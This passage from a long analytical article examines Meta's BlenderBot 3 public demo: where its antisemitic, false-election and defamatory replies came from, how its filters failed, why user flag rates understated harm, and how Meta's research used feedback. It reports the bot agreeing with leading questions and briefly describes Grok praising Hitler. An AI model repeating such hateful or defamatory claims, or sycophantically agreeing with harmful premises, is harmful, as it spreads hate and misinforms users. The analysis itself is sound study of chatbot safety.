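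Text from 2018 and 2019 would explain all of this. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the technology, suggested to CNN that the bot wrote that Trump was still president because he was in most of the older data. Marcus was speculating, but the training data supports his explanation. The Reddit collection used to train the first BlenderBot ended in July 2019, and Meta reused part of it for OPT.

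The claims about a stolen election spread after the vote in November 2020, so they can't have come from older text. They must have come from either the most recent news articles in OPT's training data, which ran to September 2021, or a web page the bot had just fetched. The source of the claim that Biden lost is less clear. It may have appeared in text the model had processed, or the model may have generated it to fit the previous sentence, since if Trump is president and Biden ran against him, Biden must have lost. When JNS asked who had won in 2020, the bot correctly named Biden, but on the same day it named Trump as the current president, and no module compared the two answers.

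The stereotypes about Jews and money are much older than the internet, and the online discussions used to train the model would have included them many times, along with complaints about Zuckerberg. The bot's claims about itself probably came from training too. People had written nearly all the conversations it learned from, and some of its fine-tuning data came from crowdworkers who chatted as invented characters. That would explain why it told Horwitz it was a plumber, CNN that it had a wife and PopSci that it had a husband.

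### Web pages

Search results could have supplied many of the same claims, but outsiders usually can't tell which ones came from a search, because most of the journalists quoted the replies without the searches behind them.

The bot's answer to Insider about the presidency said that Trump had been "indirectly elected to a four-year term via the electoral college", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than conversation. The knowledge module could well have copied it from an encyclopedia page. But OPT had also trained on Wikipedia, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the phrase came from the knowledge module or from OPT's training.

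The Schaake reply is the strongest candidate. It used her full name, which she rarely uses but a reference work would, and correctly described her political career. The rest of the sentence, about some governments and two international organisations, reads like an account of which groups have been officially listed as terrorist. If the search returned one document of each kind, the knowledge module or the reply module could have combined them, which would match Meta's explanation. However, Meta did not identify the two pieces of information or say whether they came from a search, and the model could have made the same mistake from memory.

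### The current user's words

A user could influence what the bot wrote to that user. Robertson clicked on a message that criticised Zuckerberg and found a stored note that read "I am interested in the ethics of Mark Zuckerberg." The bot had written the note about Robertson during their chat and was tailoring its replies to that interest. This is the clearest match between a reported reply and its source, because Robertson published both.

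The bot also kept notes about itself. When Cramer asked about the Talmud, it said its mother taught a Talmud class at an Orthodox synagogue in New York. Two days later it still said she taught the class, though its replies were less welcoming to visitors. A claim the bot invented in answer to one user's question could therefore persist and look like a settled belief, but only in that user's conversations.

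Leading questions probably produced some of the worst replies. The bot told PopSci that Jews "certainly are" too influential, which sounds like agreement with a question that already contained the idea, though PopSci did not print the question. The year before the launch, Dinan and colleagues had described this danger as the yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot goes along with something harmful that the user has written. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had done poorly on their test for this effect when its filters were off.

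Meta had asked users not to provoke the bot, so it matters how much goading the offensive replies took. Horwitz wrote of one bad reply: "This is from a fresh browser and a brand new conversation. Ouch." The bot therefore had no notes from earlier chats, and he had not spent days making it conspiracy-minded. He could still have asked a leading question, because it isn't clear from the tweet what he had asked. Other exchanges are better evidence of whether the bot needed leading questions. The JNS reporter brought up the Holocaust but did not suggest it was a hoax, and King's question named nobody. Horwitz also reported that the bot opened one conversation by announcing that it had found a new conspiracy theory to follow, although he did not mention a fresh browser in that case.

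The bot could give offensive replies without being baited, and baiting did not always produce them. During the hour Cramer spent baiting it, the bot wrote that its synagogue often watched films during services and that *Aladdin* was a recent favourite.

### What the filters let through

All of these replies had to get past the filters. The sentence about Jews being overrepresented among the super rich contains no slur, swearing or threat, so a keyword list has nothing to match, and a classifier has to recognise an old insinuation presented as a statistic. The Holocaust reply was phrased as a question about what other people think. The filters were hardly relevant to the false claims about the election and Schaake, because the classifier did not assess whether a message was true.

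Meanwhile, the filters intervened in other exchanges. The bot changed the subject when Robertson asked whether Zuckerberg was exploiting people and again when Robertson mentioned that Amazon owned Twitch, a video-streaming service. It refused to tell Cramer whether its synagogue had Black members. When PopSci's reporter objected to the remark about Jewish influence, the bot made a second dubious claim, about Jewish intelligence. After another objection, it apologised, wrote that it didn't want to discuss the topic any more and asked about travel plans. Meta had trained it to respond to criticism in roughly this way, but it did so two replies late.

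A chatbot can repeat strangers' views without any retraining. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model, live for 16 hours, rather than the model itself. The change had restored old instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. By xAI's account, Grok echoed extremist posts because they were in its input. Leading questions affected BlenderBot 3 in much the same way, but its conversations were private, so a troll could provoke a vile reply only in their own chat, whereas anyone's post in a public thread could influence Grok's replies there.

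### Meta's figures

Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied to the criticism on Monday 8 August in a statement that Meta AI added to its launch announcement. She called some of the replies painful to see, and argued that researchers need public demonstrations to build chatbots robust enough for real products. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback. Users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

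That comes to about 286 inappropriate messages, 3,500 nonsensical ones and 2,600 off-topic ones. The first figure is surely too low, since most people gave no feedback. Cramer, for example, could have flagged any message but flagged none. The figure also leaves out most of the election replies that had embarrassed Meta, because a user who read that Trump was president would more naturally have called the reply nonsensical than inappropriate.

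Even taken at face value, a flag rate of 0.11%, or roughly one message in 900, is compatible with everything the press reported. If flagged messages fell at random, someone who read 50 replies would have about a 5% chance of seeing one, and 286 flagged messages are enough to supply a week of news stories. Journalists who kept returning to the topics of elections and Jews were also likely to see more of them than the average visitor. Before the public launch, Meta had reported that 0.16% of replies were flagged as rude or inappropriate, so by this measure the bot did slightly better during its worst week of publicity than before the launch. The figure is a rough guide to how often ordinary users complained, but it can't show how bad the worst replies were or whether a filter should have caught them.

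### The argument over releasing it

Some critics thought Meta should not have released the bot to the public at all. Abraham Cooper, a rabbi at the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, wanted Meta to take it down until it had worked out how to block hate. He told JNS that technology companies use difficulty as an excuse when they don't want to make the effort.

Others objected to Meta relying on the public to find the bot's faults. Horwitz summed up Meta's attitude as "our job to build it, your job to point out where it's abhorrent". Schaake told The Daily Dot that society "is not a pool of people to experiment on", and that people should ask themselves whether they want to spend their time helping Facebook develop its AI. The page did ask visitors for unpaid help. Before starting, they had to tick a box that included a pledge to report untrue or offensive statements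 "to help improve future research".

The same box is also central to Meta's defence. Visitors were adults, they knew before typing anything that the bot was likely to write something false or offensive, and they could leave at any time. Meta also published its safety tests and offered the models to other researchers. These precautions follow much of the advice in a 2021 framework for releasing chatbots by Dinan and colleagues, including Y-Lan Boureau, who also worked on BlenderBot 3. Under the framework, developers should consider a system's intended use, audience and possible harms, test for those harms, seek outside views, and plan for policies, transparency and improvement through feedback. But the framework is a set of questions with no pass mark, so although following it is evidence of care, it doesn't prove that the release was justified.

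Horwitz had called it irresponsible to train models on the open internet and on users' messages. In the same thread, he withdrew the word "irresponsible" and came to accept the release, because it was a demonstration that let people find flaws before someone built a product. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, also thought Meta's argument was fair enough, but worried that testing only in the United States would build American assumptions into later products. Germany, where he lived, also has much stricter laws on Holocaust denial.

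The defence holds for the people who used the bot, but one of the terms they agreed to was odd. Visitors promised not to trigger offensive statements on purpose, so anyone who deliberately tested the filters, as Cramer did, was breaking the rules of an experiment meant to find the filters' weaknesses.

It does much less for Schaake, who had not ticked any box. A user's consent can't cover a false accusation against someone else, and a warning that the bot makes things up protects that person only if everyone who sees a screenshot of the accusation also sees the warning. Schaake had a public record that made the claim easy to disprove. She was more worried about people without such a record, such as someone under a repressive government to whom a bot attributes the wrong opinion. Tim Turner, a British data protection specialist, told The Daily Dot that she had grounds for a complaint about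 inaccurate personal data. Schaake never considered suing, and told The New York Times that she would not have known where to start. Later updates seemed to stop the bot from calling her a terrorist, and Meta closed the project in June 2023.

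## Who talked to the bot and how reliable their feedback was

Reporters held only a handful of the conversations with BlenderBot 3. Meta collected hundreds of thousands more from members of the public, whom its researchers call "organic users" to distinguish them from paid testers. The researchers wanted these users' reactions to the bot's replies as training data. Meta also cited the reactions as evidence of how safe the bot was, but they were unreliable for that purpose.

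### How people gave feedback

Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any of the bot's messages. Clicking thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: the message was off topic or ignored the user, it was nonsensical or incorrect, it was rude or inappropriate, it looked like spam, or it had some other fault. According to ParlAI's launch report, the bot then apologised with a stock sentence and asked an open question about its mistake. The user could answer in their own words, and the conversation carried on.

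Users usually ignored the feedback buttons. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* that people gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 5% or 6% of the bot's messages in the early data, and that users did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. The paper also notes that unhappy users tend to complain in their next message instead. If someone typed "did you even read that?" without clicking a button, the complaint would not appear in any count of flagged messages.

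Meta could share a conversation with other researchers, after removing identifying details, unless the user unticked a box that stayed on screen throughout. All the figures for the public deployment therefore cover only people who left the box ticked, and they may underrepresent the most intimate and most abusive conversations.

ParlAI eventually released more than 353,000 conversations, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Its report on BlenderBot 3x analyzes in detail the 227,637 of these conversations collected between 5 August and 17 November 2022, which averaged 23 messages each. In that period, 31% of users rated at least one message, but only 19% of conversations contained any rating. Users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages, split almost evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

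### Standard and adversarial conversations

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the live system's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this measure, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. ParlAI's summary says that around 30% of participants behaved this way, but the method classifies conversations rather than people, and one person could have had several. The 30% is closer to the share of users' messages that came from adversarial conversations, which was 29%.

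The researchers call the 5% cut-off relatively arbitrary and also tried 2% and 1%. The choice matters a lot because most conversations were short. At 5%, one flag is enough to classify a conversation as adversarial if it has fewer than 20 messages, while a conversation of average length needs two. At 1%, one flag is enough in any conversation of fewer than 100 messages, so the adversarial group includes nearly everyone who set off the classifier even once. It also includes more long conversations, which have more chances to contain a flag. At 1%, adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages and standard ones 16.

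To see how the two groups differed, the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 messages from both sides. Three people labelled each message good or bad, giving a reason if it was bad, and the majority decided. Each pair of numbers in the table lists standard conversations first and adversarial ones second.

| Cut-off for flagged messages | Conversations counted as adversarial | Users' messages rated good | Bot's messages rated good | Bot's messages rated inappropriate |
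|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 75.4% / 45.5% | 85.5% / 77.2% | 0.59% / 2.4% |
| 2% | 42% | 79.6% / 52.5% | 87.3% / 78.2% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 80.7% / 55.2% | 87.8% / 79.0% | 0.3% / 1.8% |

Any single figure for how much of the public was hostile therefore depends on the cut-off used. The label also doesn't establish what a person intended. The classifier could flag someone several times for describing an assault they had suffered, yet might never flag a troll who asked polite leading questions. Still, crowdworkers judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in conversations labelled adversarial at the 5% cut-off, compared with 4.8% in standard ones.

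Across all conversations, crowdworkers rated 83.1% of the bot's messages good, but only 66.3% of the users'. This doesn't mean the bot was better at conversation. The crowdworkers were judging whether each message was a good response, and Meta had trained the bot on conversations in which crowdworkers tried to write good responses, while users had no such task. The most common fault in users' messages, at 10.7%, was ignoring the bot's last message, which a person may do because that message was dull or wrong.

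The bot's own faults were mostly failures to follow the conversation. Crowdworkers found that it ignored the user's last message in 6.4% of its replies, made no sense in 6.0%, and was inappropriate in 1.1%. Every kind of fault was more common in adversarial conversations. The safety filter may have caused some of the ignored messages by changing the subject.

ParlAI's researchers concluded that most of the bot's unsafe messages came from conversations with adversarial users, who either goaded it or were abusive themselves. Multiplying the rates of inappropriate messages by the number of messages supports this, but how strongly depends on the cut-off. With a 5% cut-off, adversarial conversations contained about 19,000 inappropriate bot messages and standard ones about 12,000. With a 1% cut-off, the totals are about 32,000 and 3,000. These totals are rough because they are extrapolated from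 perhaps 70 messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate in a sample of about 6,000.

The split also doesn't account for the order of events. If the bot insulted someone and that person swore back, the swearing could put the conversation in the adversarial group, and the bot's insult would then count as provoked by a hostile user. Even in conversations where the classifier had flagged almost nothing, about three bot messages per thousand were inappropriate.

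### What users' flags missed

Crowdworkers also judged messages that users had already rated, which makes it possible to check the users' feedback.

| User's reaction to a bot message | Share of bot messages | Rated good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | about 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 2.26% | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 1.04% | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% |
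| Thumbs-down: other | 0.21% | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% |

Crowdworkers thought 54.2% of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate were bad in some way, compared with 17.5% of those that users did not flag. A thumbs-down was therefore useful to someone building a training set, but nearly half of the flagged messages seemed fine to most of the crowdworkers who read them.

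The crowdworkers were not necessarily right when they disagreed with users. The bot had not been talking to them, and a remark that hurts one person can look harmless to three strangers. ParlAI's researchers took the disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to judge conversation. Sabotage does not seem to be the main cause, since feedback in adversarial conversations was only a little less reliable. Crowdworkers rated as good 50.0% of the messages flagged as inappropriate in those conversations, compared with 44.0% in standard ones. They agreed with off-topic flags slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in standard ones.

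Missing flags are a bigger problem than doubtful ones. Users flagged about 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% to be so, roughly eleven times as many. The rate at which users flag messages depends on three things:

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of messages that really are inappropriate, r is the chance that a user flags an inappropriate message, and f is the chance that a user flags an acceptable one. People who quote a flag rate as a measure of safety want to know b, but the rate depends just as much on r.

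If the crowdworkers' judgements are correct, users flagged at most about 5% of the bot's inappropriate messages. Users flagged 0.10% of all its messages, and at most 54.2% of those flags were justified. Justified flags therefore covered at most about 0.054% of its messages, while 1.1% were inappropriate. Even if every flag had been justified, users would have caught only about one in eleven of the inappropriate messages.

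Flag rates can't show how much more often the bot was inappropriate in one group of conversations than in another, because r, the share of inappropriate messages that users flagged, was not constant. According to crowdworkers, the bot was inappropriate four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, yet users flagged 0.104% of its messages as inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.099% in standard ones. By the same calculation, r was at most about 9% in standard conversations and 2% in adversarial ones. Someone trying to make a chatbot say something vile has little reason to report it when it does.

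The flag rate can therefore stay flat while the bot's behaviour gets much worse, if its audience also becomes more hostile. Multiplying the rate by 11 would not correct for this, because the right multiplier was about 6 for one group and 23 for the other. This effect may also explain why the 0.11% that Meta published during the worst week of press coverage looked unremarkable.

### The trial before launch

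Meta's other published safety rate, the 0.16% of replies that users flagged as rude or inappropriate, came from a trial with members of the public before the launch. Meta AI's announcement presented it as the result of the "most stringent safety test". ParlAI's launch report gives the number of messages as 9,197, so the rate is based on about 15 flags. With so few, chance could easily have produced anything from 8 to 25 flags, or 0.09% to 0.27%. The trial therefore can't show whether the bot was safer or less safe than in the autumn, when the rate was 0.10%.

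The team also ran the 3-billion-parameter version, and users flagged 0.04% of its 15,088 messages, or about six. By this measure it was safer than the large model, whose messages were flagged four times as often, although it had done worse with three of the four kinds of prompt in the automatic tests. Either those tests were misleading or the two groups of users differed in what they provoked and what they chose to report.

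Crowdworkers also checked the feedback from this trial, and agreed with 70% of the thumbs-ups and 79% of the thumbs-downs. This check counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement with a thumbs-down easy to reach. In the later check, a majority of the crowdworkers judging each message had to call it bad, and only about half of the messages with a thumbs-down met that standard. Agreement with a thumbs-up in the earlier check required all three crowdworkers to approve, which probably explains why that figure was lower than in the later data.

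### Whether press coverage changed the users

ParlAI's researchers reported in 2023 that people in this trial behaved quite differently from those who came after launch. During the trial, far fewer conversations were adversarial, the safety classifier was triggered less often, and people talked much less about divisive politics or about Facebook, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. The researchers partly attributed the change after launch to news articles and social media posts.

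This is plausible, since readers who had just seen the bot insult Zuckerberg would naturally want to try it themselves, and early visitors made up a good part of the total. Meta had counted 70,000 conversations by 8 August. But the researchers gave no figures for the change, and the ratings they published from the trial do not clearly show it. In the trial, crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be bad and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The corresponding figures after launch were 33.6% bad and 10.3% inappropriate, so bad messages were slightly more common than in the trial, but rude ones were slightly less common.

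The two accounts can be reconciled. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, quote the same 31% and 42% for a subset of the early conversations, and their own later labels cover only 527 user messages from 81 conversations. In a sample that small, a few persistent trolls could have written most of the rude messages while nearly everyone else was polite. The rating method may also have differed. If one rater's objection was enough to count a user's message as bad, as in the check on thumbs-downs, the 31% is too high to compare with a figure based on a majority vote.

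The researchers' impression deserves some weight because they had seen the conversations. Comparing the share of messages the classifier flagged in the trial with the share it flagged in each week after launch would settle the matter. But this comparison would not separate the effect of press coverage from the effect of opening the page to everyone, because the two happened within days of each other.

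### How the web page affected feedback

ParlAI's researchers also thought the page's design influenced how people behaved. They contrasted it with the fantasy game LIGHT, whose players had mostly behaved well. Visitors to BlenderBot 3's page had nothing to do except talk to a chatbot, so many of them talked about the chatbot or tested it.

A separate team at Meta, with several of the same members, studied the page. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (HCI stands for human-computer interaction), paid 40 people in the United States $100 each for a 90-minute session. Each person chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale, and then gave a long interview. Half of them saw a simple, abstract face on the page and half did not.

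The interviews suggest that so few people used the buttons because rating a message meant stopping the conversation, thinking about something else and then remembering where they had left off. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and would not evaluate the bot until the chat was over. Another gave a similar reason for not opening the window that explained where a message had come from. People were most interested in those explanations when the bot had made a mistake or written nonsense.

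If that holds outside the study, the unrated messages are not a random sample of the conversation. People would rate when they have lost interest or when something jars, so better conversations would produce less feedback. The participants' predictions would not have revealed this. They rated their willingness to help the research by giving feedback at about 3.9 out of 5 on average, but more than two-thirds of the people who used the public page never rated a message.

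The face clearly affected one rating, the bot's emotional awareness. People who saw the face rated it 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who did not, a gap far too large to be chance. They also found the bot more engaging, by 3.8 to 3.2, but that result was borderline, and one borderline result is not surprising among the 13 comparisons in the table. They were more willing to give feedback too, by 4.1 to 3.6, but with 40 people that difference could easily be chance. Most participants did not notice the face affecting their experience.

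ParlAI's report on BlenderBot 3x cites this study as finding that a friendly face "can help engage users in friendly conversations", but the study does not support that. Ratings of the bot's friendliness were almost identical with and without the face, at 4.2 and 4.1, and the questionnaire did not measure how friendly the users were. The study could hardly have tested a remedy for trolls, because the participants were paid volunteers with a researcher present, and they rated the bot's offensiveness at 1.0 or 1.2 on average, on a scale that starts at 1.

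Behrooz and colleagues proposed asking for feedback when it would interrupt less, such as between topics or when a user's attention seemed to be drifting. They also suggested letting the bot ask for a rating within the conversation. Either change might have produced more ratings from people who were enjoying themselves, but neither would have given people trying to make the bot offensive a reason to report that they had succeeded.

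## Which kinds of feedback improve a chatbot: the experiments before launch

Developers can learn from a thumbs-down that a chatbot's reply failed, but not what the bot should have done instead. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) tested how much more a chatbot improves when people also explain or correct its mistakes. They ran the study before BlenderBot 3's launch and collected all the feedback from crowdworkers, not the public.

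The researchers first asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. This produced 1,108 tasks, including finding a small hypoallergenic dog, choosing gravel for a driveway and finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then picked a task, tried to complete it by chatting with a bot, and judged each of its replies. More than 700 people took part over about six months, according to the version of the study Xu and colleagues published in 2023.

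The resulting dataset is Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search, or FITS. It holds just over 14,000 conversations with about 210,000 messages, half of them from bots. Meta AI reported more than 20,000 conversations. The study's breakdown adds up to about 22,000, but its second round of training data appears to include the first, so the larger figure probably includes some conversations twice.

### One failed reply, four kinds of feedback

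In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks about motor racing: what is happening in F1 these days? The bot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The user can give four kinds of feedback on this reply, and the researchers needed a different training method for each.

The simplest kind of feedback is a rating, in which a crowdworker marks a reply as bad. A rating contains no text for the chatbot to imitate, so the researchers used ratings to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would find a reply good or bad. In a method called reranking, the chatbot writes several candidate replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the chatbot on the winning candidates.

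The crowdworker also explains in free text that the bot searched for the wrong type of F1. The researchers trained the chatbot to predict such explanations from the conversation, a method used for the self-feeding chatbot in 2019. They marked the input to separate this task from ordinary replies, so that the bot would not start criticising its users.

Next, the crowdworker says which step failed. Here it was the search, so the crowdworker writes a better query, "Formula 1 news", and the researchers train the search-query module to produce it for the same conversation. If the query had been good but the bot had used the wrong part of the results, the crowdworker would have selected a relevant passage, and the researchers would have used it to train the knowledge module.

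The last kind of feedback is a better answer, which crowdworkers wrote only when they blamed neither the search query nor the use of the results. For the F1 question, a better answer might have been "The new season starts in March. Do you follow a particular team?" The researchers fine-tuned the reply module on these answers.

Corrections also kept a weak bot from getting stuck during the conversation. The bot had to use the new query or passage on its next turn, and if the crowdworker had written a better answer, the conversation continued as though the bot had given it. With this help, crowdworkers completed their task in 90.4% of conversations.

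### What each kind of feedback achieved

Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on the first round of feedback. Each had about 3 billion parameters. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) describes SeeKeR's design, which BlenderBot 3 later extended. SeeKeR works in three separate steps: it searches, picks out a useful passage and writes a reply. Crowdworkers chatted with the retrained bots, and the table shows the share of replies they judged good. Director, which appears in two rows, is a method that uses ratings to guide the choice of each word.

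| Feedback used in training | SeeKeR | BlenderBot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 33.2% |
| Free-text explanations | 51.3% | 37.0% |
| Better answers | 52.2% | 40.3% |
| Ratings, with reranking | 53.7% | 36.1% |
| Ratings, with Director | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Corrections to the failed step | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Corrections to the failed step and ratings, with Director | 59.1% | 47.0% |

Every kind of feedback helped both bots, and corrections to the failed step helped more than better answers alone. Plain ratings helped SeeKeR more than better answers did, but helped BlenderBot 2 less. This may be because reranking can only choose among replies the bot is able to write, and SeeKeR already wrote good ones more often.

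The experiments also gave only weak evidence that the improvement carried over to new tasks. The researchers set aside 114 tasks that did not appear in the training data and used an F1 score to measure how many words the bots' replies shared with the crowdworkers' better answers. SeeKeR scored 20.8 out of 100 before any training on feedback, 19.5 after training on better answers and 19.9 after training on step corrections. The combination with Director scored 20.9, which rose to 21.5 after training on the second round of data. F1 is a crude measure, since a good reply can use different words, and the retrained models did assign higher probability to the better answers, as measured by perplexity.

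### Why it helps to correct the step that failed

Training the reply module on a good answer about Formula 1 racing would not stop the bot from searching for "F1 metric", so the next time someone asked about F1, the reply module would again receive a passage about classifiers.

The errors that crowdworkers recorded for SeeKeR fit this explanation. After training on better answers, 11.1% of its replies had errors from a bad search query and 12.7% from poor use of the results. After training on step corrections, those shares were 8.6% and 10.5%. Other faults in the reply were about equally common, at 12.0% and 12.2%. Together, these differences make up the whole 4.5-percentage-point gap in good replies between the two methods.

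Shuster and colleagues had already shown how much SeeKeR's final reply depends on the earlier steps. On a different set of conversations, its replies scored 16.7 for word overlap with a human's when it did its own searching. The score rose to 20.1 when the researchers gave the same model the right documents, and to 24.5 when they gave it the right passage.

BlenderBot 2 writes its reply directly from the documents, without a separate module to pick out a passage first. Corrected queries reduced its search errors, but with no such module, it made more errors in using the results after training on step corrections (20.8%) than after training on better answers (18.3%).

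Step-level training also had the advantage of more data. The first round of training data contained 18,655 corrections, and only 6,601 of them were better answers. According to Shi and colleagues, step-level training of BlenderBot 2 used all three kinds of correction, while the other method used only the better answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether one corrected query is worth more than one better answer. It does support asking people where the bot went wrong, because otherwise the developers would lose nearly two-thirds of the corrections.

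### How Director uses bad examples

Ordinary training only makes example text more likely, so it can't make direct use of replies that people disliked. Director can use both good and bad examples because it has two output layers, or "heads" (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, *DIRECTOR*, 2022).

The language-model head gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The classifier head estimates, for each of those words, the probability that the text would be acceptable if that word came next. The two heads share the rest of the model, and the software combines their outputs before choosing a word:

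P(word) = P_LM(word) × P_class(word)^γ / Z

Here P_LM is the language-model head's probability and P_class is the classifier head's. Z is the sum of the products for all the words, so dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1. The exponent γ (gamma) sets the classifier's weight, and at γ = 0 Director behaves like an ordinary language model.

In a made-up example, a user has insulted the bot, and its reply so far is "You are being". For simplicity, only three words can come next.

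| Next word | Language-model head | Classifier head | Combined, γ = 1 | Combined, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.00005% |
| unfair | 30% | 90% | 56% | 53% |
| funny | 20% | 95% | 39% | 47% |

The language model alone would most likely return the insult. With γ = 1, the product for "stupid" is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. The three products add up to 0.485, so the probability of "stupid" is about 5%. With γ = 5, it is almost zero. Xu and colleagues set γ to 1 in the version of SeeKeR they released with Director, while Arora and colleagues used 5 in their tests on toxic language.

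In one of those tests, Arora and colleagues gave 150 comments from a collection of toxic Wikipedia messages to a small BlenderBot model, with and without Director. People judged 107 of Director's replies safe and 43 unsafe, compared with 54 safe replies from the ordinary model. Director took about 0.3 seconds per reply, while two earlier methods that ran a separate classifier during writing took 2 and 3.7 seconds. However, raising γ made the bot worse at ordinary conversation.

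In a chatbot trained on FITS, Director's classifier head learned from crowdworkers' ratings, so it steered the bot away from unhelpful replies more than toxic ones. Director has an advantage over reranking because it influences the choice of each word as the bot writes. A reward model that scores finished replies can't help if all the candidates are bad.

### What the launch version used

The public version of BlenderBot 3 did not use Director, although Meta AI's launch announcement said that the company had combined SeeKeR and Director to build models that learn from feedback. According to the technical report by Meta's researchers, the released version used the step corrections from FITS "but not yet DIRECTOR", which the team expected to add in the next release. The offensive replies of August 2022 are therefore not evidence of how well Director works.

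Even without Director, the largest BlenderBot 3 gave good replies 64.8% of the time on FITS tasks, compared with 43.0% for OPT, the model it started from, when the researchers showed OPT a few examples. Xu and colleagues concluded that feedback on small bots can improve a much larger one. They may well be right, but BlenderBot 3 had also trained on many other conversation datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from FITS.

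The 31% improvement over BlenderBot 2 that Meta AI announced probably comes from the same test. Crowdworkers gave BlenderBot 2 an average overall rating of 3.09 out of 5 and BlenderBot 3 an average of 4.08, which is about 32% higher. However, BlenderBot 3 had been trained on tasks of this kind, and the version of BlenderBot 2 in the test had not.

### Turning complaints into better replies

The public was unlikely to supply the kind of feedback that worked best. Crowdworkers judged every reply, identified what was wrong and wrote a correction because that was their job, whereas users of the public page seldom clicked even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The page gave users no way to mark which step had failed or to enter a better search query. Xu and colleagues expected requests for detailed feedback to put people off, and thought quick ratings or free text might suit the public better. They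 also warned that hostile users, unlike the crowdworkers, who were trying to get something done with the bot, could teach it misinformation or toxic behaviour.

Shi and colleagues looked for a way to turn ordinary complaints into corrections. To imitate a public deployment, they kept the ratings and better answers for only 20% of the bot's replies in the FITS training data, but kept all the written complaints. Their system, JUICER, first trains a classifier that uses the user's next message to decide whether each unrated reply was good or bad. A second model, the reply corrector, takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and generates 60 possible replacements. The classifier picks the best one, and the chatbot trains on it.

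Shi and colleagues also tried the corrector on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. In one, the bot asks whether the user knows how to make the best pizza. The user says no and asks to be told, but the bot mentions a pizza trade fair in Las Vegas. The user objects that this doesn't answer the question. One of the corrector's replacements recommends fresh ingredients and high-quality toppings, and says the best sauce is fresh basil. This addresses the complaint, but a classifier that predicts satisfaction doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

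Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", contain no information the corrector can use. The researchers therefore compared each complaint with the bot's next message, assuming that a close match meant the bot had correctly interpreted what the user wanted. They kept about 62% of cases.

Training on the corrected replies raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%. Much of that gain did not depend on the complaints, since training on the few remaining better answers alone gave 39.4%. Adding Director brought the share to 45.5%. Director normally treats every word of a bad reply as bad, even when only the second half is at fault. Shi and colleagues stopped penalising words that also appeared in the correction, which made up 28.4% of the total. This raised the share to 47.8%, about the same as the best result that Xu and colleagues had obtained with all the ratings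 and corrections.

These results depend on how the crowdworkers behaved. In FITS, they had to explain what was wrong after every bad reply, so the presence of an explanation showed that the previous reply was bad. The classifier's accuracy, averaged equally between good and bad replies, was about 95% when it was given the next message and about 75% when it was not. Guessing would score 50%. On 81 conversations from the public page, the classifier scored only 59.7% even with the next message. Shi and colleagues also assumed that people complained in good faith. If someone complained that the bot should have agreed with a conspiracy theory, a corrector that worked as intended would write a reply agreeing with it.

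Later researchers have kept working on the idea with much stronger models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that rewrites unsatisfactory replies based on users' follow-up messages, then trains the model to prefer the rewrites to the originals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to train directly on follow-up messages, without ratings or a reward model. These messages are rarely just corrections, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message can mix a correction with a personal preference and a new request, so a training method has to separate the three.

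A complaint may also be less useful to a model that can find its own mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revised replies better without the user's feedback than with it, but the feedback led to more changes in content and fewer in style.

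## Telling trolls from helpful users

A user may click thumbs-up on an insult by mistake or for fun, and the database records the same click either way. Ju and colleagues looked for ways to distinguish "helpers", who send sound messages and feedback, from "trolls", who send careless or malicious ones. Their main idea was to judge each label alongside everything else from the same user, because one strange label may be a slip, but someone who gives ten is probably a troll.

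### The SafetyMix benchmark

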